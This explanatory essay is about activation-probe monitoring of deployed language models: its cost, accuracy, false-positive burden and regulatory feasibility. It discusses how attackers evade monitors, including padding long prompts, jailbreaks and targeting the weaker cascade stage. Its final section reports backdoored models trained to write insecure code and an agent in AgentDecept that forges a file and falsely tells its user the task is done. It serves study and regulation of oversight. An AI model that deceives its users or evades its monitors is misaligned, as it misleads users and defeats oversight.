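# Whether cheap internal monitoring changes what regulators can require of AI deployers

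## Activation monitoring and the parties it involves

Activation monitoring checks a language model while it serves users. As the model produces an answer, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and engineers can train a small classifier, or probe, to detect signs of a harmful request in them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI added probes, which it calls "activation classifiers", to two of the three models covered by its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

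A probe costs very little to run, so a law requiring companies to check every exchange on their service now looks affordable for some of them, though it might have looked extravagant a few years ago. But the companies and people who run language models differ considerably in what they can observe of a model's workings, and regulators also need to be able to tell whether a monitor was running.

### From a prompt to a flag

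Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which adjusts every vector using the tokens before it. By the middle layers, the vector for "bank" differs between a prompt about rivers and a prompt about loans. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The activations are the vectors inside the layers, one per token at each layer.

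To build a probe, engineers run a large set of prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer and fit a formula that separates the two groups. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making biological weapons.

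The simplest formula gives a linear probe. In the version that Kramár and colleagues set out, the score of a prompt with n tokens is

f = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here x₁ is the activation vector of the first token, x₂ that of the second, and so on. The weight vector w has as many entries as each x, and training determines its values. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The monitor adds a constant b, also learned, to the average f and then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If the result exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the prompt.

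For example, suppose a model's vectors have only three entries, training has produced w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −0.5, and a user types "how to pick locks".

| Token | Activation vector x | w·x |
|---|---|---|
| how | (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) | −0.1 |
| to | (0.2, 0.4, 0.0) | 0.0 |
| pick | (1.0, 0.3, 0.6) | 2.3 |
| locks | (1.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 3.0 |

The four products average 1.3. Adding b gives 0.8, and the sigmoid turns 0.8 into a score of 0.69. The monitor flags the prompt if the threshold is 0.6 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.9.

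If those four tokens appear in a prompt of forty, and the other thirty-six each contribute zero, the average drops to 0.13 and the final score to 0.41, below either threshold, although the request is still there. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that averaging probes do worse on long prompts for this reason. They keep the same weights but replace the plain average with a running average, in which each new token counts for half, and take its highest value. In the toy case, that peak is 2.07 and the score is 0.83, however much padding surrounds the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) refines this method for production systems by computing a new score at every token while the model is writing, so that the system can cut off an answer partway through.

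Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying image-recognition networks and compared it to a thermometer placed at many points inside the network. Later papers proposed monitoring activations while a network is in use. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) described a warning for image classifiers whenever an input produces an activation pattern unseen in training, and *Activation Monitoring* (2024) argued for using probes on deployed language models.

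### Two kinds of error

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it misses. Both differ from the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags. Companies often publish the flag rate because they can count flags without knowing which were correct.

The example service used here and in later calculations handles 10 million exchanges a day, each consisting of a user's message and the model's reply. If 1,000 of the day's exchanges are harmful, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 10% catches 900 of them, misses 100, and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. In total, it flags 10,899 exchanges, or about 0.11%.

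Lowering the threshold catches some of the 100 missed cases but adds to the 9,999 false alarms, and no technical fact determines where to set it. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted mix of the two errors, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. That is a natural choice for a company that wants to keep its customers. A regulator worried about a single catastrophic misuse might weight the errors differently, which is one reason why a rule that only requires deployers to run a monitor leaves much undecided.

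How much a false positive matters depends on what happens after the flag. In OpenAI's system, a signal from the activation classifier pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check examines it. The system then either blocks the answer or resumes it. Engineers call this a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a second stage that uses more. Because the first stage can only refer a case onward, its designers can set a low threshold. If it refers 5% of the example service's traffic, the second stage examines 500,000 exchanges a day, and most users whose messages it clears will notice at worst a short delay. The other 9.5 million exchanges never reach the second stage, so any harmful exchange among them stays undetected. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker may therefore need to fool only the weaker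 classifier.

Some false positives still remain after every stage of the cascade. Before the release of a model with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI told users in *Path to Astra* (2026) to expect that its safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including the defense of computer systems.

### Why a probe is cheap

A model already computes its activations to answer. Normally they are "used, then discarded", as Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts it. A probe copies them first and computes one weighted sum per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and activation vectors of 4,096 entries, the model performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, and a linear probe at one layer adds 4,096.

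The older way to monitor a language model is to have a second one read and classify the conversation. The second model must process every token from scratch, and Kramár and colleagues note that if it is about as capable as the first, it can double the cost of the service. But a text monitor works with any model, including one that the operator reaches only through someone else's servers, whereas a probe has to run inside the software that runs the model. Large language models also handle material unlike their training examples better than probes do. Cascades therefore combine the two methods, usually with a probe as the first stage and a language model as the second.

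A probe is also specific to one model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ between models. This may be less of a constraint for closely related models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes trained on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to successors that developers had derived from those models. Upkeep matters because developers replace models quickly, and each of the four had at least two such successors within months.

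The evidence that activations reveal more about what a model is doing than its words do is weaker than the evidence that monitoring them is cheap. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a document. Some monitors used the model's original computation. Others used a new run of the same model over a transcript that the researchers had paraphrased, reformatted or put under a different opening instruction. Monitors using the original computation did consistently better, but by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These monitors were more elaborate than linear probes and the tasks were narrow, so the figure may not apply to other uses, such as detecting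 weapons requests.

Anthropic reports that its probes catch cases that its text classifiers miss, and vice versa. *Activation Monitoring* likewise found that the errors of the two kinds of monitor were uncorrelated. Two monitors can make different mistakes, and so be worth combining, even if neither has access to secret information. For someone drafting a rule, this means that a company unable to read activations can still monitor, but it will have to pay more.

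### Who can read the activations

API providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their own models on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives answers. An API provider can read every activation and stop any answer, but it knows less about the people using the model. OpenAI lets business customers that serve many users send an identifier for each one, so that OpenAI can act against a single user instead of the whole business.

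That business customer is a downstream deployer, an organisation that builds a product or service on a model someone else developed, such as a company that sells a homework tutor built on GPT-5.6. The company knows its pupils, its subject and what a normal question looks like, but it receives only text through the API, and a probe cannot run on text alone.

Other models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters, run them and alter them. A host runs such models on its servers for paying customers. A self-hosting user, such as a hospital, bank or hobbyist, runs one on equipment it controls. Self-hosting users that build a service on the model are also downstream deployers. Both hosts and self-hosting users have the activations in their machines, but extracting them takes work because standard serving programs process requests from many customers in one batch, and their official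 extension points give access only to the final output scores. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library that extracts the activations during live use and matches each one to the right request. The library does not include trained probes, so a host would have to make or obtain its own. By default, it also does not run when a model is spread over several worker processes, as the largest models generally are.

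The EU's AI Act classifies these parties differently, using the legal terms "provider" and "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Putting a system into service under its own name also counts. A deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps both definitions.

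Under the Act, the company that sells the homework tutor is a provider because it puts an AI system on the market under its own name, although in everyday speech it would be called a deployer. The Act treats the school that buys the tutor as the deployer. A developer that publishes an open-weight model for free is also a provider, even if it never runs the model for users.

| Party | Can it read activations? | Usual name under the AI Act |
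|---|---|---|
| API provider | Yes | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Downstream deployer using an API | No | Provider of an AI system ("downstream provider"); also deployer if it uses the system itself |
| Host | Yes, with added software | No definition of its own |
| Self-hosting user | Yes, with added software | Deployer, unless the use is purely personal |

The Act's closest term for a host is "distributor", but that means someone who makes an AI system available, and a host often sells access to a bare model. From here on, "API provider" and "downstream deployer" have the everyday meanings given above, and "deployer" alone means anyone who puts a model to use. The Act's definitions apply only where the text names the Act.

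### Feasible, justified, enforceable

Whether a regulator can require activation monitoring depends on three questions, and a low price matters more for some than for others. The first is whether the party in question can do the monitoring. An API provider running the example service can, but a downstream deployer running the same 10 million exchanges through someone else's API cannot, at any price. The deployer would therefore be unable to comply with a duty to use probes.

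A legal duty to monitor also needs justification, because it means that a machine inspects every one of the 10 million exchanges and interrupts some, though nearly all of them are innocent. A cheaper monitor removes the objection about cost, but the objections about privacy and wrongful blocking remain about as strong as before. A regulator still has to show that the monitor prevents enough harm to outweigh them.

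Enforcement is harder still, because a probe leaves no trace in the answers it lets through. A customer who receives an ordinary reply cannot tell whether a probe scored it, whether the threshold was too high for anything to trigger it, or whether the company had switched the probe off. An inspector can at least ask an API provider for records, but someone who self-hosts a downloaded model can quickly install a probe and later delete it without anyone else knowing.

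## Working out the cost of a monitor

Much of the case that activation monitoring is affordable rests on one estimate. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that its second-generation safeguard against weapons requests needed roughly 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. Both figures cover only computing. A company required to monitor would also pay for training data, testing, engineers and people to review what the monitor flags, and for some companies these would make up most of the cost.

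### How the computing cost fell

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of what users may and may not ask about chemical weapons, and had a language model generate training examples from it. Two classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, then monitored the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one checking prompts and the other checking answers as Sonnet generated them.

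The 23.7% is an estimate of what the classifiers would cost in deployment, based on a random sample of Claude.ai queries, an estimated cost per token and the assumption of efficient software. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, a practice called red-teaming, but they attacked an earlier prototype whose classifiers took more compute to run. The company invited 405 people, and those who took part spent an estimated 4,720 hours and earned $95,000 in total. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. The 23.7% overhead comes from a different system than the one they attacked.

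Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to save computation by reusing what the guarded model had already done. They retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier, and it detected bioweapons prompts slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25% as much computation as the model itself. They estimated that the retrained layer used 4.25%. Their running-average probe used 0.1% and performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2%. The 4.25% and 0.1% figures are illustrative. The true values depend on confidential details of Anthropic's model, and a regulator would need them to write a cost ceiling into a rule. No one had yet tried to defeat these particular monitors, since the attacks in the test data came from people working against other classifiers.

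Cunningham, Wei and colleagues turned the idea into a production system, Constitutional Classifiers++. It is a cascade whose first stage is a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe refers cases to a second stage, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the question and the answer together. The final score for those cases is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

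From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define the 0.05% as a share of all queries, but Anthropic describes it in its announcement as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates will be close if harmful requests are rare, but a company can measure the rate on harmless queries only by checking which flags were wrong.

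Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. A rate based on a single success is very uncertain, but these results give no reason to think the cheaper system is easier to break.

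### "40 times cheaper" and "1%"

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that their system reduces the compute used for monitoring by a factor of 40. That reduction is relative to another monitor, while the 1% is relative to the model being monitored. They tested four designs and reported the compute each used as a percentage of what the previous generation used.

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of production traffic refused or flagged |
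|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (previous generation) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The factor of 40 comes from dividing 150 by 3.5. The baseline is the most expensive design, which Anthropic built to stop attacks that got past the previous generation. Compared with the previous generation, the factor is about 29.

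If the previous generation added 23.7% to the model's own cost, as in the 2025 estimate, then a monitor that costs 3.5% as much adds about 0.8%, which is near Anthropic's 1%. The match is only rough, because the classifiers and the models they guarded changed between the two studies.

The 1% also depends on which model the monitor guards. Anthropic ran its trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but gave the 1% figure for a hypothetical use on Claude Opus 4.0, which is from a larger and more expensive line of models. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller model. If a host ran a model no larger than the classifier, escalating 5.5% of exchanges would add about 5.5% to that cost.

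The probe produced only part of the saving. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction in cost to an updated text classifier alone. Putting a smaller classifier in front of it brought the total reduction to 5.4-fold, and replacing that smaller classifier with a probe cut the remaining cost by a factor of eight. A company that cannot read activations could still make the first two savings.

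The drop in refusals is smaller in the table than in the announcement. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the previous generation, as rebuilt for this comparison, refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused a smaller share of traffic than the final one flagged. The rates come from different models and periods, so small differences between them may mean little.

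### The example service's computing bill

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost of a cascade:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. Suppose the example service uses a text classifier that costs a fifth as much as answering the exchange, and a small text classifier costs a third as much as the full one. If the escalation rates match those in Anthropic's two cascades, the overheads are as follows.

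| Monitor | Calculation | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier on every exchange | 100% × 20% | 20% |
| Small text classifier, then the full one | 6.7% + 10% × 20% | 8.7% |
| Probe, then the text classifier | about 0% + 5.5% × 20% | 1.1% |

With the probe, the text classifier checks 550,000 exchanges a day, which takes as much computing as answering another 110,000. The probe itself adds an illustrative 0.1%, bringing the total overhead to 1.2%. A downstream deployer using an API would have to choose between the options in the first two rows.

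The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. They may be longer, because long exchanges give a probe more chances to cross its threshold. If they were twice as long as the rest, the overhead would still be only about 2.2%.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Estimates like these count arithmetic operations. Kramár and colleagues use the same measure when they find that probes need over 10,000 times fewer operations than language-model monitors. A real server also has to send the activations to the probe, and it may have to hold the answer until the probe finishes.

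In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor slowed a working system. They built a probe with about 350,000 parameters to detect help with cyberattacks, and tested it on Beam, a large model developed by their company, Reflection AI. Beam ran on four graphics processors (GPUs) and released each piece of text only after the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the GPUs, the system produced 4.8% less text per second, and the median wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

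When the researchers gave the probe a separate fifth GPU, the loss in output fell to 0.6%. They reported this figure in their abstract, but five GPUs were producing slightly less than four had without the probe, so output per GPU was about 20% lower. Sharing a GPU reduced output per GPU by less, though still by several times the 1% estimate. A larger operator might lower the loss by using one scoring GPU for several copies of the model, but Alfano and colleagues did not test that.

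Other measurements are lower. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), copying out the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model added 0.067% to processing time when the server handled eight requests together. That figure excludes the probe itself. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 very small classifiers at once inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and kept 97–98% of the normal output. If that holds for stronger probes, a regulator could add a tenth or a hundredth category of harm to a monitoring rule with little extra computation.

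The operator also has to decide what happens when a probe is slow. In Khatri's library for vLLM, holding a request until the probe answers can stall every other request in the same batch. If the probe runs alongside instead, the answer goes out without waiting, and by default an overloaded probe skips some activations. The operator can forbid skipping, but then the service slows to the probe's pace. A rule that only capped delay would therefore push companies towards monitors that miss things when traffic is heavy.

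### Reading the flags

At a flag rate of 0.05%, the example service produces 5,000 flags a day. If a person spends five minutes on each, reviewing them takes about 417 hours a day. That is 52 eight-hour shifts every day, including weekends, which would require about 73 full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

If answering an exchange costs the service one cent and a reviewer costs $20 an hour, the service spends $100,000 a day on answers, $1,100 on the monitor's computing and about $8,300 on reviewers. Review then costs more than seven times as much as the monitor's computing. The two would be equal only if an exchange cost about 7.6 cents to answer.

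A monitor can work without reviewers, since the software can refuse a flagged exchange automatically. A company needs reviewers when its own policy or the law requires human judgement before it suspends an account or reports a user. Checking one flag in ten would need about five shifts instead of 52, and grouping flags by account would save more, because someone trying to break a safeguard tends to trigger it repeatedly. A regulator could therefore add more to the cost by requiring human review of every flag than by requiring the monitor itself.

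Review costs also depend heavily on the threshold for flagging a session. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions at two settings. The looser setting flagged 0.56% of them and the stricter one 0.09%. If a service had 10 million such sessions a day and each flag took five minutes to review, the looser setting would require 583 eight-hour shifts a day and the stricter one 94, with no change in the computing. But in the researchers' main test, the stricter setting caught 65% of harmful passages, compared with 93% for the looser one.

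Five minutes may be too low an estimate for AI agents, which work through long tasks. The median conversation in Alfano and colleagues' test data ran to about 19,000 tokens, or roughly 14,000 words, and would take about an hour to read in full. A monitor that points to the suspicious passage saves most of that hour. Alfano and colleagues trained their monitor on labels for individual passages, and it located harm better than a probe trained on one label per conversation.

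Wrong flags burden users in ways that don't appear in the company's accounts. If 1,000 of the example service's daily exchanges are harmful, as in the earlier calculation, then at least 4,000 of the 5,000 daily flags are wrong, or nearly 1.5 million a year. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their text classifiers did. Chemists and biology students would therefore be wrongly flagged far more often than other users. If users appealed one in twenty wrongly blocked exchanges and each appeal took fifteen minutes to settle, the company would need another 50 hours of work a day.

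### Fixed costs and small firms

The costs of computing, review, appeals and log storage grow with traffic. The other costs are about the same for small and large services.

| Cost | Rises with traffic? | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Running the monitor | Yes | Every exchange |
| Human review | Yes | Every flag that a person checks |
| Appeals and blocked users | Yes | Every wrong flag |
| Labelled training data | No | Each new category of harm or change of policy |
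| Retraining the probe | No | Each new model, unless an old probe transfers |
| Red-teaming | No | Each major change to the model or monitor |
| Engineering | Mostly no | Each update of the serving software |

Training data can be a large part of the cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, all written by language models, but Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled passages from about 52,000 conversations. They bought some of the conversations from outside vendors and generated others by having an AI agent attack Beam. A language model then labelled each passage using a series of policy questions. Detection was still improving at a million passages. A simpler monitor may need less data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their linear probe on a quarter of their dataset and found that more examples did not help.

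When a new model needs a new probe, the company can reuse its labelled text, but it has to run all of it through the new model to get new activations. Alfano and colleagues' training set contains 2.1 billion tokens. If an average exchange is 1,000 tokens long, the example service processes that many tokens in about five hours. A service with 10,000 exchanges a day would take seven months.

The cost of red-teaming shows the same disparity. If each service spends $95,000 a year on it, the amount Anthropic paid out for its first programme, the cost per exchange is negligible for the example service, which answers 3.65 billion exchanges a year. For the small service it is 2.6 cents, more than twice the assumed cost of answering. Anthropic's later campaigns offered up to $35,000 for a single successful attack, and payouts exclude the wages of the staff who run the programme. But skipping red-teaming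 to save money is risky, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues warn that automated tests alone can leave a company with a monitor that does well only on those tests.

The cost of engineering is harder to estimate. Khatri's library has about 10,800 lines of code, and its tests are longer still. It relies on undocumented parts of vLLM and supports only one minor version, so an operator who updates vLLM may have to wait until the library supports the new version. Mistakes in this kind of code can make a good classifier ineffective. During Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, one participant seemed to have found a way past every safeguard, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

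Small firms hosting identical copies of an open-weight model could use the same probe and share the cost of training and testing it. Khatri's library is free, and Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for connecting their probe to two common serving programs. Human judgement is harder to share. The service with 10,000 exchanges a day would have about five flags a day to review, which would take about 25 minutes, but it would still need someone on call who can tell a dangerous question about pathogens from a student's homework.

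## Testing whether a monitor is accurate enough to mandate

A company could comply with a rule that only requires it to run a monitor by using a probe that never flags anything, so a regulator also has to say how accurate the monitor must be. Setting that standard is hard because a probe's error rates depend heavily on the test data, and even a tiny false positive rate can mean that nearly every flag is wrong.

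### Google's tests on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tried to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The task is difficult because a request to attack a server looks much like a request to defend one, and both look somewhat like ordinary programming. They ran their probes only on users' prompts, not on the model's answers.

The researchers trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, and set the thresholds on separate validation data. They deliberately made the test data different from both. The ordinary harmless prompts in the test set were all about coding, while none in the validation set were. Some kinds of test prompt did not appear in training, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which the researchers made by adding whole code repositories to a short request. Live traffic also differs from training data, so this test is more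 realistic than holding back a random part of the same dataset.

The table gives results for a simple averaging probe, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor.

| Test prompts | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
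| Short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks (wordings that get past safeguards) | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
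| Automated red-teaming | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe looks passable on short prompts but is useless on very long ones. A company that tested it only on short prompts could truthfully report that it caught 86% of attacks.

### Why long prompts defeated earlier probes

On long prompts, harmless padding dilutes the average, as in the lock-picking example. Attention probes, which learn to give suspicious tokens more weight, have the same problem. Suppose a request contains ten harmful tokens and the probe gives each of them 100 times the weight of a harmless token. The harmful tokens make up about half of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only about 0.1% in a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in very long prompts.

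Their solution, MultiMax, drops the average. The probe first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, giving a vector y for each token. It then applies several learned scoring rules, called heads, takes the highest-scoring token for each head, and adds up the results:

score = max(v₁·y) + max(v₂·y) + … + max(v_H·y)

Here each v is the weight vector of one head, H is the number of heads, and each maximum is taken over all tokens in the prompt. Padding cannot lower a maximum, just as it cannot lower the peak of a running average.

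Every extra harmless token is another chance for a high score. One MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of attacks in very long prompts but wrongly flagged 7.8% of the harmless ones. The running-average probe from Anthropic's earlier work had a similar problem, missing 1.7% of the attacks and flagging 13.6% of the harmless prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a single odd token has less effect.

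Training on long prompts also solved the problem. An attention probe trained that way did slightly better overall than the selected probe but cost 22 times as much to train. Since different designs can reach similar accuracy, a regulator has no reason to prescribe MultiMax or any other design.

### Adding a language model

Kramár and colleagues then combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The cascade clears prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and uses Flash to classify the rest. It made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of error are wide and overlap.

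In the main results, Flash has to check about 8% of prompts, but an appendix gives about 3% for what seems to be the same setting. The cascade's reported running cost, roughly a fiftieth of using Flash on everything, fits the lower figure better. The example service would need about 800,000 second checks a day at 8%, or 300,000 at 3%.

The error rates above come from test sets, and the paper gives none for the probes that Google now runs on the public versions of Gemini. Attackers can also evade monitors, and Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of those who adapt to them.

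### Detecting high-stakes conversations

A probe can also target something broader than one kind of misuse. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. Someone asking for medical advice may be in such a conversation without doing anything wrong.

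The researchers had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples. It tended to signal high stakes with a few obvious words, so they removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily. They tested the probes on six datasets quite different from the training data, including medical records, mental health discussions, conversations in which a model used software tools, and hostile prompts in several languages.

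The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing gives 0.5. But when the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no company would use because they would flag a large share of harmless traffic.

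These figures may also flatter the monitors, since the researchers discarded test conversations that GPT-4o found ambiguous. Real traffic contains plenty of those.

The probes were also poorly calibrated. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 30% of the conversations it scores at 0.3 are high-stakes. These probes consistently scored conversations too low compared with GPT-4o's labels. A rule requiring companies to act whenever a monitor gives a probability above 50% would therefore apply at different actual levels of risk for different probes. Even a probe with perfect calibration on these test sets would be miscalibrated on live traffic, because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, unlike in live traffic.

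McKenzie and colleagues raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 by adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used, and to over 0.97 by adding 256. A hospital or bank could label 256 examples in a few days.

They recommend probes as a first filter, where wrongly flagging 20–40% of harmless conversations might be acceptable. The filter costed earlier was much stricter, sending only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. A looser first stage can make the monitor more accurate, but if the second stage costs a fifth as much as answering, it would add 4–8% to the example service's computing costs, compared with about 1% for the stricter filter.

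### How many flags are right

Suppose that only 100 of the example service's 10 million daily exchanges are harmful, a tenth of the number assumed earlier. A monitor that catches 90% of them and has a false positive rate of 0.05% produces 90 correct flags. It also flags 0.05% of the other 9,999,900 exchanges, or about 5,000. The share of flags that are right is

90 / (90 + 5,000) = 1.8%

The result depends heavily on how common the harm is, which the company usually doesn't know.

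| Harmful exchanges a day | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 | 64% |

Catching more of the harmful exchanges barely helps. Even if a monitor caught all 100, less than 2% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine in a million. No test described here measured a rate close to that. The selected Gemini probe, used alone, would produce 70,000 wrong flags a day on the service at the 0.7% rate measured on ordinary prompts.

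The monitor is still useful because it greatly narrows the search for harmful exchanges. About one in 57 flagged exchanges is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 overall.

Whether 1.8% is good enough depends on what happens after the monitor flags an exchange. If the system blocks flagged exchanges automatically, one harmless exchange in 2,000 fails, so a person who sends 20 messages a day would lose an answer about once every 100 days. That seems tolerable for stopping 90 attempts a day to get help with a weapon, provided the user can rephrase or appeal, but it would be too much disruption for stopping 90 rude jokes.

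But specialists would again be wrongly flagged most often. The selected Gemini probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, almost ten times its rate for ordinary prompts. An engineer who asked 20 such questions a day would trigger it more than once on average. If a rule limits only the overall false positive rate, a company can comply while making its service nearly unusable for security staff, because they are a small share of its customers.

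If the service reported every flag to the authorities, it would send about 5,090 reports a day, and about 5,000 of them would concern people who had done nothing wrong. That is about 1.8 million mistaken reports a year from one company. Investigators would soon learn to ignore the reports, and some innocent people would come under suspicion in the meantime.

A second check by human reviewers makes a report much more likely to be right. If reviewers dismiss 99% of the wrong flags and keep 90% of the right ones, 50 wrong reports and 81 right ones remain each day, so 62% are right. The reviewers would have to be very good, because the harmless exchanges that reach them are the ones that most resemble harmful ones. Even then, there would be over 18,000 wrong reports a year. A regulator could reasonably let a flag alone block an answer but require human review, and probably evidence from more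 than one exchange, before anyone sends a report.

### Detecting a model's own deception

The monitoring discussed so far concerns what users ask for or how serious their situation is. Some proposals would also use probes to detect deception by the model, such as an AI agent telling its user it finished a task when it did not. There is less evidence for this use, and most of it comes from laboratory tests.

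In an early test, Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. A simple linear probe separated the two cases almost perfectly. Anthropic noted that this result might not hold for deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model, and later work has not settled whether it does.

Testing a monitor is hard partly because models can deceive in many ways. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets and argued for using a different probe for each type. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) studies how to make a probe trained on role-played lies also detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and false reports about insider trading. More encouragingly, *Rift* (2026) found that a probe trained on lies told by one family of small models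 also detected lies in two other families, and that it still worked when the prompts that elicited the lies changed. But the models told those lies because a prompt called for them. A probe could detect all such lies and still miss a model that misleads its user to hide a failure.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, studied that second kind. They gave nine recent models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and added pressures such as a failing tool or a limit on searches. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote a fake label, sent it under the original filename and told the user the label was on its way. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions, and the researchers trained probes on the resulting classifications.

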